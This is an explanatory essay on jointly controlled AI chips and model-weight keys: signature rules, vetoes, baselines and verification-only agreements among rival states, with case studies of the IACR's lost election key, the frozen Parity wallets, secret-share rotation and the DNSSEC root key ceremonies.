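This works only for chips that B and C can check. If A has 100,000 chips and says that 5,000 were lost in shipment, the others cannot tell whether those 5,000 are lost or running version 1 in a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each chip could also need its own operating licence, which the authorities would verifiably deny to missing chips. But whoever issued these licences could switch off any particular user's chips.

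Another remedy is meant to stop an approver from signing both version 2 and an extension of version 1. Each approver would keep its private key inside a guarantee processor, which would put a serial number or a date on everything it signed and would not sign two documents that let different versions run at the same time. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to future research.

An approver can easily prove that it signed something, but Petrie and Aarne note that proving it did not sign something would probably take evidence from every device that holds its key. An approver with a backup key in a second device could use one device to sign version 2 and the other to sign the secret extension, unless the two shared a record. Without a backup, an approver would lose its key if the device broke, and nobody could then change the rules, because every change needs its signature. An approver that had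 learned to break into guarantee processors could also extract its own key and sign anything with it.

Proof of the installed version looks more useful in the near term. It doesn't prevent a secret extension, but it limits A to using one on chips it has hidden, and A's rivals already have intelligence agencies that would look for those chips.

### Changes that need fewer signatures

Extending version 1 also preserves any flaw that A refuses to let the others repair. A partial remedy is to require different numbers of signatures for different types of change. Petrie and Aarne suggest a large majority for an update to the whole system, and a smaller one for changing a setting within a fixed range. For instance, A, B and C could agree unanimously that the limit on training runs must lie between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ calculations, and let any two of them move it within that range. If version 1 had set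 the limit at 10²⁶, B and C could have halved it without A. They would still need A's signature for new kinds of rule and for most repairs.

Aarne and Petrie also consider replacing unanimity with a vote, in which powerful states could have more votes than others and even large companies might negotiate for one. If there are ten votes and a change needs seven, the smallest blocking set is four votes, so a state needs that many for a veto of its own. (Aarne and Petrie give the number needed as n − k, which would be three here and is one too few.)

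If a state can be outvoted, the others could slow down a type of chip that it uses more than they do, or threaten to do so to make it share its technology. Aarne and Petrie therefore expect every major state to insist on enough votes for a veto, which would in effect bring back the unanimity rule. They think states that fear a single country becoming too powerful might accept majority voting if none of them knew which country it would be.

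### Something to fall back on

If a chip's rules expired, it could fall back on a permanent *baseline ruleset* instead of locking. This ruleset would always allow some uses, whatever the approvers did, and Aarne and Petrie compare it to a bill of rights. For example, it might let a chip run any job as long as the chip belonged to a small group with slow connections to the outside. It might also let the chip run particular models that the authorities had previously certified as safe.

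In the dispute between the three approvers, C's hospitals could then have kept using their certified models after 30 June, while its laboratories stopped training new ones. A and B would have had much less to bargain with. Aarne and Petrie think a good enough baseline could make extensions unnecessary and majority voting easier to accept, although a major state would probably still not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely.

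A baseline is useful only if nobody can take it away, but then nobody can reliably repair it either. If researchers discover five years later that a certified model can help someone make a weapon, the chips will still run it. The designers also have to decide in advance how much the baseline allows. If it allows too much, expired rules will hardly restrict anyone, and if it allows too little, it will be almost the same as a lock. Aarne and Petrie think early versions of flexHEG would probably have to do without a baseline.

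### Rules that can only loosen

Under a *ratchet*, new rules could permit more than the old ones but never less. The simplest way to do this is to let each version of the rules remain valid indefinitely and make updates voluntary, since owners will install an update only if it gives them something they want. If the approvers cannot agree, the existing rules stay in force and no chip is locked.

Chip rules that can only be loosened have to start strict. Aarne and Petrie imagine a serious AI accident that convinces governments of the danger but leaves them unsure how far it extends. New chips might then block all jobs above a moderate size, and the approvers would add exceptions as they learned which jobs were safe. Data centres that only run approved models could use the restricted chips first, and research could move to them gradually after a pause.

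The method has two large gaps. Owners could ignore an update that closed a loophole. And as researchers find ways to do more with less computation, jobs below the original size limit could become dangerous.

Dalrymple had hoped for a more general version, in which an update could permanently rule out certain kinds of future rules. For example, the approvers could promise never to make chips report to a government, and the chips would reject any later update that broke the promise. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, concluded that this was probably not feasible in early versions. Engineers would have to define a phrase such as "adding a backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to detect one, and put the definition in software that nobody could correct. The approvers might also decline to limit their own power.

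### The case for keeping the veto

Aarne and Petrie also give an argument for letting every approver keep a veto over everything. Advanced AI could affect the whole world and perhaps threaten human survival, so it may be reasonable to require the consent of all the main parties before anyone can develop it. They also describe how a veto could help countries that are behind, which would rarely use it but could use the possibility to persuade the leaders to slow down or share their technology.

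The argument is much stronger for research than for services people already rely on. Aarne and Petrie say a veto would be more workable if it covered only chips for research and development, and chips that run finished models could fall back on a baseline. Under that arrangement, C would have lost some months of research on 30 June, but hospitals would have kept their systems.

Even so, A and B stopped C's research because they wanted C's model, not because they thought the research was too dangerous. By this argument, they may have been entitled to do this, so the treaty would have to define the veto's purpose.

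### When one approver escapes the rules

The rules for signing matter much less if an approver can disable the guarantee processors on its own chips. Opening enclosures one at a time would be slow, but a software flaw might free a very large number of chips from the rules at once. Suppose A finds such a flaw and tells no one.

If an extension needs all three signatures, A can refuse to sign. The chips in B and C then lock on the expiry date, while A's keep running.

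If B and C can extend version 1 without A, they avoid the lock but remain bound by the old limits. Lifting those limits requires a new version, which A must sign. B and C could look for the flaw themselves, start making chips without guarantee processors, or threaten A by other means, but A keeps its lead in the meantime. A baseline would not help much either, because it would not allow the large training runs that B and C need to catch up.

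A rule letting any two approvers remove the third would let them escape, but it would also have let A and B expel C in May instead of bargaining with it, and then write whatever rules they liked. A scheme can protect honest approvers from being outvoted or protect the others from a dishonest approver, but it is hard to see how signatures alone could do both, because a chip cannot check which approver is honest.

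Aarne and Petrie think that the mere possibility of such a one-sided escape could make many important states reject jointly enforced rules.

### Agreements that only verify

They compare this scheme with an agreement in which the chips enforce nothing. Each country would use its guarantee processors to prove that it had kept its promises, such as not training any model above a certain size. If a country broke its promise or would not provide the proof, the others would respond by other means, and would probably stop complying themselves.

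Countries would still have to agree on the limits, but no chip would need a joint signature to keep working, so an approver could not lock anyone's chips by staying silent. If one country cheated, the others could abandon the limits without its permission.

Aarne and Petrie use a simple model of two rival powers to explain why this could also make cheating less tempting. They give continued cooperation a value of 1, winning an AI race a value of 1.5, and losing it or suffering a catastrophe a value of 0. They assume a race would carry a 10% chance of catastrophe. If p is the cheat's chance of winning when there is no catastrophe, cheating has an expected value of 1.5 × 0.9 × p, which is higher than the value of cooperating only if p is above about 74%.

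With verification alone, the other side can start racing as soon as it detects the cheating, so p should stay fairly close to 50%. At 50%, cheating is worth about 0.68, less than complying. Under jointly enforced rules, the other side has to free its own chips from those rules before it can race. If the delay raised p to 85%, cheating would be worth about 1.15.

The result is sensitive to how much a country values winning. If winning is worth 2 instead of 1.5, cheating is the better choice whenever p is above 56%, so even a short head start might be enough. The model also gives losing to a rival the same value as a catastrophe, which Aarne and Petrie admit may make racing look less attractive than it is. The model doesn't calculate how long a head start a cheating country would get under either kind of agreement, so the conclusion depends on Aarne and Petrie's judgement of that.

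Aarne and Petrie also see an important weakness in agreements that only verify compliance. Every country keeps large numbers of unrestricted chips and could switch them to forbidden work at once if the agreement collapsed. Jointly enforced rules would be safer if a country could gain a decisive advantage by breaking the rules for perhaps only a few hours. They did not find such an advantage plausible in 2025, and concluded that verification alone would probably be more stable, provided it was enough to deal with the risks.

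In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple argue that developers could use hardware to prove that a model had passed safety tests without revealing sensitive information, and that countries could then export AI chips more widely.

### Promises with an end date

Petrie and colleagues suggest a compromise in which each country locks its own chips into a rule for a fixed period. Nobody else signs the rule, but the country cannot cancel it early, and others can check that it is in force. Two rivals might each make a six-month commitment and promise to renew it two months before it expires. If one did not renew by then, the other would have two months to prepare.

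If negotiations fail, the chips become unrestricted when the commitments end, so a country cannot shut down its rivals' chips by doing nothing. For the same reason, the arrangement cannot stop a country from leaving. A country that has secretly broken its own controls would still have an advantage until its rival's commitment expired.

### Shutting down a building instead

More recent work has not settled who should break a deadlock. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, four of which include kill switches. It treats controls on chips as one layer of protection, along with inspectors, cameras and measurements of power use. If all of these leave doubt about what a data centre is doing, the last resort is to cut off its electricity.

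Cutting the power affects one site, whereas an expired ruleset would lock chips in every country. Cutting the power also works on a chip whose guarantee processor no longer works. But it requires all the chips to be in monitored buildings, and someone has to give the order. Koopmanschap and Barten examine only the technical side, not the institutions that would decide whether to cut the power and settle disputes about that decision.

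## Keys lost for good: the IACR election of 2025 and the Parity wallets of 2017

A lost key may be impossible to recover, whereas inspectors who cut off a data centre's electricity can turn it back on. Outside AI, joint control has already ended in permanent loss for the IACR, an association of cryptographers, in its 2025 election, and for the owners of several hundred Parity cryptocurrency wallets in 2017.

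### An election nobody could count

The International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) runs the main academic conferences on cryptography. In 2025 it held an online election for three directors, a president, a vice president, a treasurer and a secretary, according to its election page. Turner reports in *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* that voting ran from 17 October to 16 November.

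Members voted through Helios, an open-source system that encrypts the ballots. The three members of the election committee acted as trustees. As heise online's *WTF* explains, each trustee had to generate a private key, and nobody could read the result without all three. In effect, the private keys add up to the decryption key, just as additive shares of a model's weights add up to the weights, so two trustees could not work out the decryption key on their own.

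After voting closed, two trustees uploaded their parts of the decryption, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his key. In an announcement reproduced in *When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025), the association attributed the loss to "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could obtain or verify the result. The trustees had generated their own keys, so no dealer could have kept a copy.

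The association had required all three keys so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes. It now announced a 2-of-3 threshold and written procedures for looking after keys. Yung resigned as a trustee, and Michel Abdalla, whose term as president was ending, took his place.

The new threshold lets any two trustees collude, which the original was meant to prevent. In reply to Schneier's (2025) blog post, *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, one reader raised this objection and another recommended a 3-of-5 rule. Requiring three of four trustees would also have kept any two from colluding, and the association could still have counted the votes after losing one key. But according to the announcement, the committee's three members served as trustees under the association's bylaws, so lowering the threshold may have been quicker than finding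 a place for a fourth.

The second election ran from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and voter list. It appears to have gone smoothly, since the IACR board page shows all seven posts filled for terms from 2026 to 2028.

Voting again was a small burden. About a quarter of the members voted in the 2024 election, casting 932 votes, according to the minutes of an IACR board meeting. If as many people voted in the rerun and each took fifteen minutes, they spent about 230 hours in total. The rerun gave the association a valid result but did not recover the original one. Some members may have changed their minds or voted in only one of the two elections, so nobody can tell whether the first would have chosen the same people.

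### How 587 wallets stopped working

Ethereum is a network of computers that keep a shared ledger of payments in a currency called ether and run programs stored on that ledger. Parity Technologies made software for the network, including multisignature wallets, which pay out only when enough of their owners have signed. It released a new version of the wallet on 20 July 2017, after a major hack of the old one.

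Each new wallet held its own money and list of owners, but very little code. It passed every request to a library, a single program that carried out requests for all the wallets. According to the technology site HackerNoon, Parity had fixed the library's address in the wallets' code, so they could not use any other library.

Parity had built the library like a wallet but had never given it an owner. On 6 November, a user known as devops199 called the function that sets up a new wallet. The law firm Proskauer explains that devops199 was the first to call it and so became the library's owner. An owner could delete the library, and devops199 did so, apparently without understanding what it was.

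*Parity Multisig Wallet Bug Locks 513k ETH* (2017), a timeline of the incident, puts the deletion at 3:25 pm UTC. Devops199 reported it to Parity 29 minutes later, and Parity warned the public at 7:51 pm. A quicker warning would not have saved the money, because nobody could undo the deletion.

In its report on the incident, quoted by the security company Sophos, Parity counted 587 blocked wallets holding 513,774.16 ether. IBTimes UK's *Ethereum wallet firm was warned about critical bug* put their value at $162 million. Someone had recommended in August that Parity set up the library properly, which would have prevented the takeover, but Parity took this as a suggested improvement and left it for a later update.

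### Why the owners' keys were useless

Suppose a wallet had five owners and needed three signatures. After 6 November, the money would not move even if all five signed the same payment. The wallet would pass the request to the library's address, which no longer held any code to check the signatures or send the ether.

Counting key holders would not have revealed this danger. It normally takes three owners to block a payment from a 3-of-5 wallet, but one stranger with no key to any of the 587 wallets blocked payments from all of them by deleting a program they depended on.

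The owners could have regained access to their wallets if the wallets had let enough of them sign to choose a new library. But the library also held the code that checked signatures, so this would have worked only if each wallet had kept its own copy of that code.

Some of the AI proposals could fail in a similar way. Five organisations might each hold a share of a decryption key but use the same program to decide when to release their shares, so one faulty update could stop all five. They could usually reinstall the old program, which the Parity wallet owners could not do on Ethereum. A sealed chip is closer to the Parity case. If a fault disables the part of a guarantee processor that checks signatures on new rules, the approvers cannot repair it with a signed update, even if all of them sign.

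### The dispute over changing Ethereum's rules

Patrick McCorry, a cryptocurrency researcher, told Fortune (2017) that only a *hard fork* could reactivate the library. A hard fork is a change to the network's rules that old versions of its software will not accept. Everyone who runs the network has to adopt it, and if some refuse, the network can split into two networks with separate currencies.

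The community discussed two proposals. EIP-156, which predated the freeze, would have created a general way to reclaim ether from certain common kinds of stuck account. EIP-999, from 2018, was aimed at the Parity wallets and would have put a working copy of the library back at the old address.

The case for restoring the library was good. The ledger still showed who owned each wallet, so it was clear who should get the money. Restoring the library would not have taken ether from anyone else or required the network to reverse a payment. The owners had done nothing wrong beyond trusting Parity's code.

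Ethereum had made a more drastic exception in 2016, when it changed its ledger to return ether that an attacker had taken from The DAO, an investment fund run by a program. A minority rejected the change and kept the old ledger going as Ethereum Classic, which still exists.

Opponents of a rescue could also cite that precedent as evidence that a rescue could split the network. People use Ethereum partly because they expect its programs to run as written, even if the majority later dislikes the outcome. If a majority can release one group's money, a government could press it to freeze another's. Others who had lost ether through faulty code would also ask for help, and someone would have to choose among them. Parity was an awkward company to rescue because it made software that people used to run the network and had been warned about the flaw.

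The objections are a weak account of what would have happened to these 587 wallets, but they are much stronger as a warning about who would decide the next case. A recovery rule built into the wallets would have avoided most of the dispute, because every owner would have accepted it before depositing money.

The community never agreed on a rescue. Ethereum adopted neither proposal, and the ether stayed frozen.

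### Votes, money and weights

Nobody could decrypt the result of the IACR's first election, whatever the members agreed to do, but the members could replace it by voting again. The Parity wallet owners had no similar way to replace their $162 million of ether. However, the network's participants could have released it at any time by agreeing to change the network's rules, so what began as a technical loss continued because thousands of people refused to make that change.

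If the holders of an AI model's decryption key lose too many shares, their position is more like the association's. No vote will decrypt the weights, but the developer can train the model again if it still has the data, the code and enough chips. That takes far more work than fifteen minutes a person. Because training involves random choices, it also produces a different model. The developer has to repeat the safety tests, and customers may find that the new model behaves differently.

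Developers save copies of a model as it trains, which can limit the damage if the keys to the final weights are lost. Suppose a model cost $1 billion to train and its developer can still read a copy saved when 90% of the money had been spent. Finishing the training again would cost about $100 million. But a thief who took that copy could also finish the model for about $100 million, so the saved copy needs nearly as much protection as the final weights.

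### What another copy costs

A developer can keep a spare key in case one is lost, but each spare is another key that could be stolen. The same choice arises in Estonia's internet voting system, which long relied on a single decryption key in a secure device.

The table puts rough numbers on this for the $1 billion model. It assumes that each copy of the whole key has a 1% chance of being destroyed in a given year and a 0.5% chance of being stolen, all independently, and that the thief already has the encrypted weights. The percentages are invented for illustration.

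| Copies of the key | Chance of losing all of them | Chance that a thief gets one | Expected cost of retraining per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.5% | $10 million |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1.0% | $100,000 |
| 3 | 0.0001% | 1.5% | $1,000 |

The second copy saves $9.9 million a year on average and adds about half a percentage point to the chance of theft. On these figures, it is worth having if a theft would do less than about $2 billion of damage. The third copy adds about as much risk but saves only $99,000, so it is worth having only if a theft would do less than about $20 million of damage. Theft of a model that could help someone make a weapon might do more than $2 billion of damage, in which case even the second copy would be a mistake.

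Backing up the shares is safer than backing up the whole key. If each holder in a 3-of-5 scheme keeps a spare copy of their own share in another building, a fire in one building leaves at least one copy of every share. A thief who finds one spare still needs shares from two other holders.

Spare copies of the encrypted weights do not help when the key is lost, because they need the same key. A useful backup has to be encrypted under a different key, preferably one with different holders. Those holders can decrypt the weights without the original holders' consent, so they have to be at least as hard to corrupt as the original group.

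The developer may also have a decrypted copy running on its servers when it discovers the loss. If it can get the weights out of those servers, it can encrypt them again under a new key and lose nothing. To discover a missing share before a power cut erases the last running copy, the holders could meet every month to decrypt a small test file with the same key, without touching the model.

### A lost key and a refused signature

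If a key holder refuses to sign, the developer can answer the holder's objection, offer money or ask a court to order a signature. It can also wait, because the holder may change their mind or hand over to a successor with a different view. None of these options works if the holder no longer has the key.

Other people may be unable to tell whether a trustee has lost a key or is withholding it. As Turner notes, anyone could see on the election's public page that one trustee had not uploaded his part. The page could not show the reason. There is no evidence that Yung's loss was anything but an accident, but in another election a trustee who expected a bad result could pretend to have lost a key in order to get a second vote. Such a trustee would have gained little from the association's response, because it kept the same candidates and voters and replaced the trustee.

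A holder who objects to an AI model has more to gain from falsely claiming to have lost a key. Openly refusing to use the key invites pressure and perhaps a court order, whereas a claimed loss may force the developer to spend months retraining. Monthly key tests would make a false claim harder to believe. A holder who took part in a test on Monday and reports a lost key on Wednesday, just after losing a vote on deployment, will attract suspicion. The report could still be true, and a court cannot make someone produce a key that no longer exists.

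## Replacing key holders, and the example of the internet's root key

A group can protect itself against lost keys by replacing them while enough holders still have theirs. Suppose each holder in a 3-of-5 scheme has a 10% chance per year of losing their key for good, a figure invented for illustration. If the group never replaces lost keys, there is a 33% chance that fewer than three keys are left after five years. If it replaces them once a year, its chance of losing access within five years falls to about 4%. If it replaces them every three months, the chance falls to about 0.3%.

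Replacing a shared key or its holders, known as rotation, takes as many of the current holders as using the key does. Any group large enough to block the key's use can therefore also block rotation.

A group can give its current members new shares, pass the same secret to new members, or make a new key and re-encrypt the data. These methods protect against different risks, and none of them works once too many shares are lost.

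### Fresh shares for the same holders

*Proactive Secret Sharing* (Herzberg, Jarecki, Krawczyk and Yung, 1995) introduced the first method, *refreshing*, to guard against a thief who breaks into one holder's computer this year and another's the next. If the shares never change, the thief eventually has enough of them to reconstruct the secret.

The earlier example of Shamir's method hid the number 5 on the line 5 + 3x, modulo 11, and gave three holders the shares 8, 0 and 3. To refresh the shares, each holder secretly picks a line that is zero at x = 0 and sends every other holder its value at that holder's point. Each holder then adds the two values they receive, and their own line's value at their own point, to their old share. If the holders pick x, 6x and 8x, the lines add up to 15x, which is 4x modulo 11, so the new shares are 1, 8 and 4. These lie on the line 5 + 7x, so the secret is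 still 5.

A thief who has the first holder's old share, 8, and the second holder's new share, also 8, would draw a flat line through them and wrongly conclude that the secret was 8. The thief has to steal two shares from the same period, so refreshing the shares every month leaves at most a month to steal both.

A dishonest holder could ruin the secret by sending values from a line that isn't zero at x = 0, so the 1995 scheme includes checks that expose this. The scheme also lets the other holders rebuild the share of a holder whose computer has failed. All the holders have to delete their old shares once they have new ones, because the old shares can still be combined to recover the secret.

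### Passing the secret to a new group

*Resharing* moves the secret to different people without assembling it in one place:

1. At least t of the old holders agree to take part.
2. Each of them treats their own share as a secret and splits it among the members of the new group.
3. Each new member multiplies the pieces by fixed numbers, which depend only on which old holders took part, and adds up the results.
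4. The old holders delete their shares.

Suppose the first and third holders in the example, whose shares are 8 and 3, want to pass the secret to three new people. For this pair, the secret is always the remainder when 7 times the first share plus 5 times the third is divided by 11. Here the sum is 56 + 15 = 71, which leaves 5. The same formula works on pieces of the shares. The first holder hides the 8 on the line 8 + 2x, and the third hides the 3 on the line 3 + 4x.

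| New member | Piece from the first old holder | Piece from the third old holder | 7 × first piece + 5 × third piece | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10 | 7 | 105 | 6 |
| Two | 1 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Three | 3 | 4 | 41 | 8 |

The new shares lie on the line 5 + x, so any two new members can recover the secret, 5, although nobody saw it during the handover. The new group can also have a different size or threshold. If the two old holders had used parabolas and each sent out five pieces, they would have created a 3-of-5 scheme.

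*CHURP* (Maram and colleagues, 2019) adapts resharing to groups whose members change constantly, such as the computers that run a blockchain. An attacker who controls too few members of the old or the new group to learn the secret from either one might still learn it by combining information from both. CHURP prevents this by raising the number of pieces needed to recover the secret during the handover.

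### What former holders can still do

The second old holder took no part in the resharing above and still has the share 0. If the first old holder secretly kept the 8, the two of them can draw the old line and recover the secret, which has not changed. The new group cannot prevent this or detect it.

The old shares become harmless once fewer than t remain, so at least n − t + 1 old holders must delete theirs. This is also the size of the smallest blocking set. In a 3-of-5 scheme, three holders must delete their shares, and the others have to trust that they did, because nobody can prove that no copy of a file exists.

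If three founders left Intelsat for AGI with their parts of its 6-of-9 key, the other six would all have to take part to reshare the key. At least four of them would then have to delete their old parts.

Storing shares on smart cards that resist copying avoids some of this, because a holder who hands the card to a successor no longer has a share. The successor has to trust that the card's maker built it correctly and that nobody copied the share before it went onto the card.

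When the holders don't trust a departing colleague, a *new key* is the better remedy. They decrypt the weights, encrypt them under a key that the old shares cannot rebuild, and destroy the old encrypted files. At a gigabyte per second, encrypting a 2-terabyte model takes a little over half an hour. During the operation, the decrypted weights are on some machine, where someone could steal them.

Companies often use a quicker method, in which one key encrypts the weights and a second key encrypts the first. Replacing only the second key takes a moment because the large file of weights does not have to be re-encrypted. But anyone who has already seen the first key can still read the weights, so this method does not lock out a former holder who helped to decrypt them.

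Even full re-encryption doesn't protect copies of the old encrypted file that a thief already has, because the old shares will still open them.

### Refusing to hand over

A key holder who approves every use of a model may still refuse to step down. In a 3-of-5 scheme, one holder alone cannot prevent their own replacement, because any three of the other four can reshare the secret to a new group that excludes that person.

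The same power lets three holders expel the other two without their consent. Three holders who agree can already use the key, but if one later had doubts, that person could join the other two and block further use. The three can remove those two possible opponents in advance by resharing the secret among reliable friends.

A charter could say that changing the group takes four votes out of five. Secret sharing with a threshold of three does not enforce this rule, because any three holders can rebuild the secret and split it again however they like. Protected hardware could enforce it by limiting what holders can do with their shares. If the holders sign with separate keys, the program that checks the signatures can also require more signatures for a membership change than for an ordinary request.

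### Lists signed by old and new holders

The Update Framework, an open standard for delivering software updates securely, has a widely used rule for changing a list of signing keys. Its *root file* lists the keys a program should trust and how many of them must sign. A program that has version 1 of this file accepts version 2 only if enough of the keys in version 1 and enough of the keys in version 2 have signed it.

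Signatures from the old list show that the people in charge agreed to the change, and signatures from the new list show that enough of the new keys work. Without the new list's signatures, the old holders could mistakenly install a list of keys that nobody has, and no later list could be valid.

Suppose the list has keys A to E and requires three signatures. If holders F to J replace all five, the new file needs six signatures, three from each group. If F and G replace only D and E, signatures from A, B and C are enough, because all three are on both the old and new lists. The file is then valid even if F has already lost the new key, so a careful organisation asks every new holder to sign anyway.

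Any three old holders can block a new list by refusing to sign it. If three old keys are lost, the program will not accept any new list, and its users have to install a fresh copy with a new list built in, from a source they trust.

Former key holders can still attack a program that has been offline. It still has version 1 and works through the later versions one by one when it reconnects. If three former holders have kept their keys, they can offer it a false version 2, and the program cannot detect that everyone else received a different one.

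### The key at the top of the domain name system

The domain name system (DNS) turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses that computers use. DNSSEC, a security extension, adds signatures that show whether anyone has altered an answer. *Resolvers*, the computers that look up names for users of an internet provider or company, follow these signatures up a chain that ends at a single root key. Each resolver stores the public half of that key. If the root key's signatures expired, resolvers that check signatures could not accept any answers.

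ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet names, manages the root key through a set of functions called IANA. One operator owns the buildings and equipment, and outside volunteers help to activate the key. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a US government diagram archived in 2008, shows a different arrangement, in which several organisations each hold a share of the root key.

The 21 volunteers are called *trusted community representatives*, and none of them works for ICANN or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) gives them two jobs. Fourteen are *crypto officers*, seven at each of the two sites, and three of the seven must help activate the signing devices there. The other seven volunteers hold *recovery shares*, and any five of them can rebuild the key that decrypts the backups of the root key.

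An officer's means of activation is a smart card that stays in a deposit box at the site, and the officer keeps only the key to the box. The cards all have the same PIN, which is published in the public policy, so anyone who gets hold of three cards and a signing device can use the root key. Recovery holders keep their cards themselves, and IANA's *Common Questions on Trusted Community Representatives* suggests storing them in a box at their local bank.

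### How a ceremony works

The officers meet IANA's staff at a *key ceremony*, normally once a quarter. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) sets out the main steps:

1. Two staff members open two safes. One safe contains the signing devices and the other contains the deposit boxes, and nobody may know both combinations.
2. Each officer opens a box with their own key and a second key held by the ceremony administrator, and takes the smart card out of a sealed bag.
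3. The officers use three cards to activate a signing device.
4. Staff load a file from Verisign that lists the keys it will use to sign the root zone's records. They check that it is genuine, for instance by having a Verisign representative read out its fingerprint.
5. The device signs the lists, staff copy the signatures onto a portable drive, and they switch the device off.

According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, an internal witness records any departure from the script, and the officers vouch for the proceedings to the wider technical community.

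### Whether the volunteers have a veto

Five of the seven officers at one site could stop an ordinary ceremony there by not attending. But IANA could move the ceremony to the other site, where seven different people hold the keys to the boxes. If too many were absent there as well, staff could drill the boxes open. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) allows this when the signatures would otherwise run out, and requires staff to film the drilling.

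The officers are therefore witnesses who can delay use of the key but cannot block it permanently. The arrangement protects well against a single dishonest employee and makes it hard for a larger group to use the key unnoticed, but it would not stop ICANN from using the key against the officers' wishes. That is probably the right choice for the DNS, because users need the signatures to continue and IANA notes that no contract obliges the volunteers to turn up.

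The holders of recovery shares have more real power over the backups because their cards are not in IANA's buildings. If three of the seven lost or withheld their cards, the remaining shares could not decrypt a backup. Ordinary signing would continue, since the working devices do not need the shares. The missing cards would matter only if all of those devices failed, in which case IANA would create and publish a temporary root key.

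IANA also tries to stop losses from adding up. Recovery holders have to prove every year that they still have their cards. Under IANA's *Trusted Community Representative Roles*, a volunteer who retires attends a final ceremony to hand over to a successor, and vetted candidates wait in a backup pool. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists twelve of these candidates, as well as recovery holders who have served since 2010 and others who took over in 2022 and 2024. IANA has therefore been able to replace people one at a time, before losses left it with fewer than the five cards it needs for recovery.

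### Why signing ahead buys time

At each ceremony, the officers help to produce a whole quarter's signatures in advance. IANA divides the quarter into nine periods of about ten days, each with its own signature, valid for 21 days. The last signature therefore remains valid for about ten days of the next quarter. Each ceremony must take place at least 33 days before the quarter it covers. If staff missed that deadline, they would still have about six weeks to hold another ceremony before the existing signatures ran out.

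They needed some of that time in February 2020, when the lock on a safe at the Californian site jammed just before a ceremony. Staff postponed the ceremony for a few days while a locksmith opened the safe. Internet users noticed nothing because the existing signatures were valid until about 10 April. A scheme that needed a new signature every day would have failed within a day.

A few weeks later, because of the pandemic, IANA could no longer safely assume that officers could travel. On 7 April, it added a procedure for signing further ahead. At a ceremony later that month, a small staff used deposit-box keys that officers had sent them, while the officers watched by video. The staff produced nine months of signatures instead of three.

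Signing so far ahead creates a risk if one of the keys that Verisign uses every day is stolen. The root key's signatures authenticate those keys, so resolvers would keep trusting a stolen one until the signatures covering it expired. This is a good reason to make each signature valid for only 21 days.

The IANA policy also normally bars signatures that expire more than 180 days in the future. Under the exception made in 2020, IANA can produce signatures that expire later, but it has to store them securely and hand them to Verisign only once they are within the limit. Both operators and their senior managers have to agree to this. The stored signatures keep the system working through a long absence of the officers, but they also reduce what the officers can prevent. By the summer of 2020, an officer who had lost confidence in ICANN could not have stopped it from keeping the root zone signed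 until the following spring.

### Changing the root key itself

Replacing a volunteer does not affect resolvers, because the root key stays the same. But a new root key has to reach every resolver that checks signatures. IANA publishes it beside the old one, waits a long time before switching to the new key for signing, and then revokes the old key. *Rolling the root key* (2026), from the Asia-Pacific internet registry APNIC, quotes the standard for automatic updates, which requires a resolver to wait at least 30 days before it accepts the new key. The old key has to sign the list that contains the new one throughout that time.

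The wait makes a false key less dangerous, because a thief who briefly used the old key would have to keep up the deception for a month, giving the real operator time to respond. But the wait also means that resolvers cannot switch to a new key automatically if the old one is lost. IANA could publish a replacement the same day, but administrators would have to install it themselves or wait for a software update.

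IANA planned the first change of the root key for October 2017, but it happened a year late. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends, 2026) attributes the delay to confusing data from resolvers that had begun to report which root keys they trusted. Some reports named keys that had never been in use, and others alternated between showing the new key and showing only the old one, perhaps because several resolvers shared an address. ICANN and Verisign used the extra year to study the reports and to contact software developers and operators who had not updated. The change in October 2018 caused only a few disruptions.

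The new key was ready and no key holder had refused anything, but ICANN did not know how many resolvers would stop working if it went ahead. Postponing the change was sensible because nobody had stolen the old key. If someone had, ICANN would have had to choose between leaving the thief a working key and cutting off an unknown number of people.

Later delays had equally ordinary causes. The plan was to change the key every three years, but the pandemic disrupted the ceremonies in 2021. IANA generated a new key in 2023 but abandoned it because the manufacturer of the signing devices was ending support for them. IANA then moved to another manufacturer's devices and generated the present key in April 2024. The 2017 key signed for exactly eight years.

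### The change of October 2026

IANA added the new key to the root zone in January 2025, 21 months before using it. According to Wessels and Arends, more than 95% of the resolvers that report which keys they have had the new one by July 2026. ICANN (2026) warned in May that resolvers without the new key might be unable to look up names.

The new key began signing on 11 October. Four days later, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan and that it was looking into reports of affected systems. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated complaints but no major disruption in the first days. One administrator wrote that mail servers on older versions of the Ubuntu operating system could no longer find signed domains, so emails were not going out. The owner of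 an ASUS router found that its built-in software contained only the old key.

These reports cover only the first few days, and people whose routers stop working may not suspect the root key. Even so, an outage affecting a large share of users would have been obvious by then.

ICANN can still go back to the old root key, because it remains on resolvers' lists of trusted keys until IANA revokes it. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* schedules the revocation for 11 January 2027. Under the IANA procedure, staff can reverse every stage before the revocation.

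About 3.5% of the resolvers that send reports still trust the first root key, even though IANA revoked it in 2019. Anyone who had kept the key's private half could try to deceive those resolvers. To guard against this, IANA's policy requires staff to destroy each site's copy of an old private key at the first ceremony held there after the key has been out of use for 30 days.

IANA plans to publish each new key about two years before it takes over, so resolvers will already trust a successor if the current key is stolen or lost. This works only if the same accident does not destroy both keys. A thief could use the waiting key as soon as it was stolen, so it needs as much protection as the key in service.

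### Methods that suit model weights

The DNS can recover from the complete loss of its root key after a few weeks of disruption, because the operator can create another and ask people to trust it. But a new key cannot decrypt weights encrypted under the old one. Holders of a decryption key therefore have more reason than IANA to check every share regularly and replace a lost one immediately.

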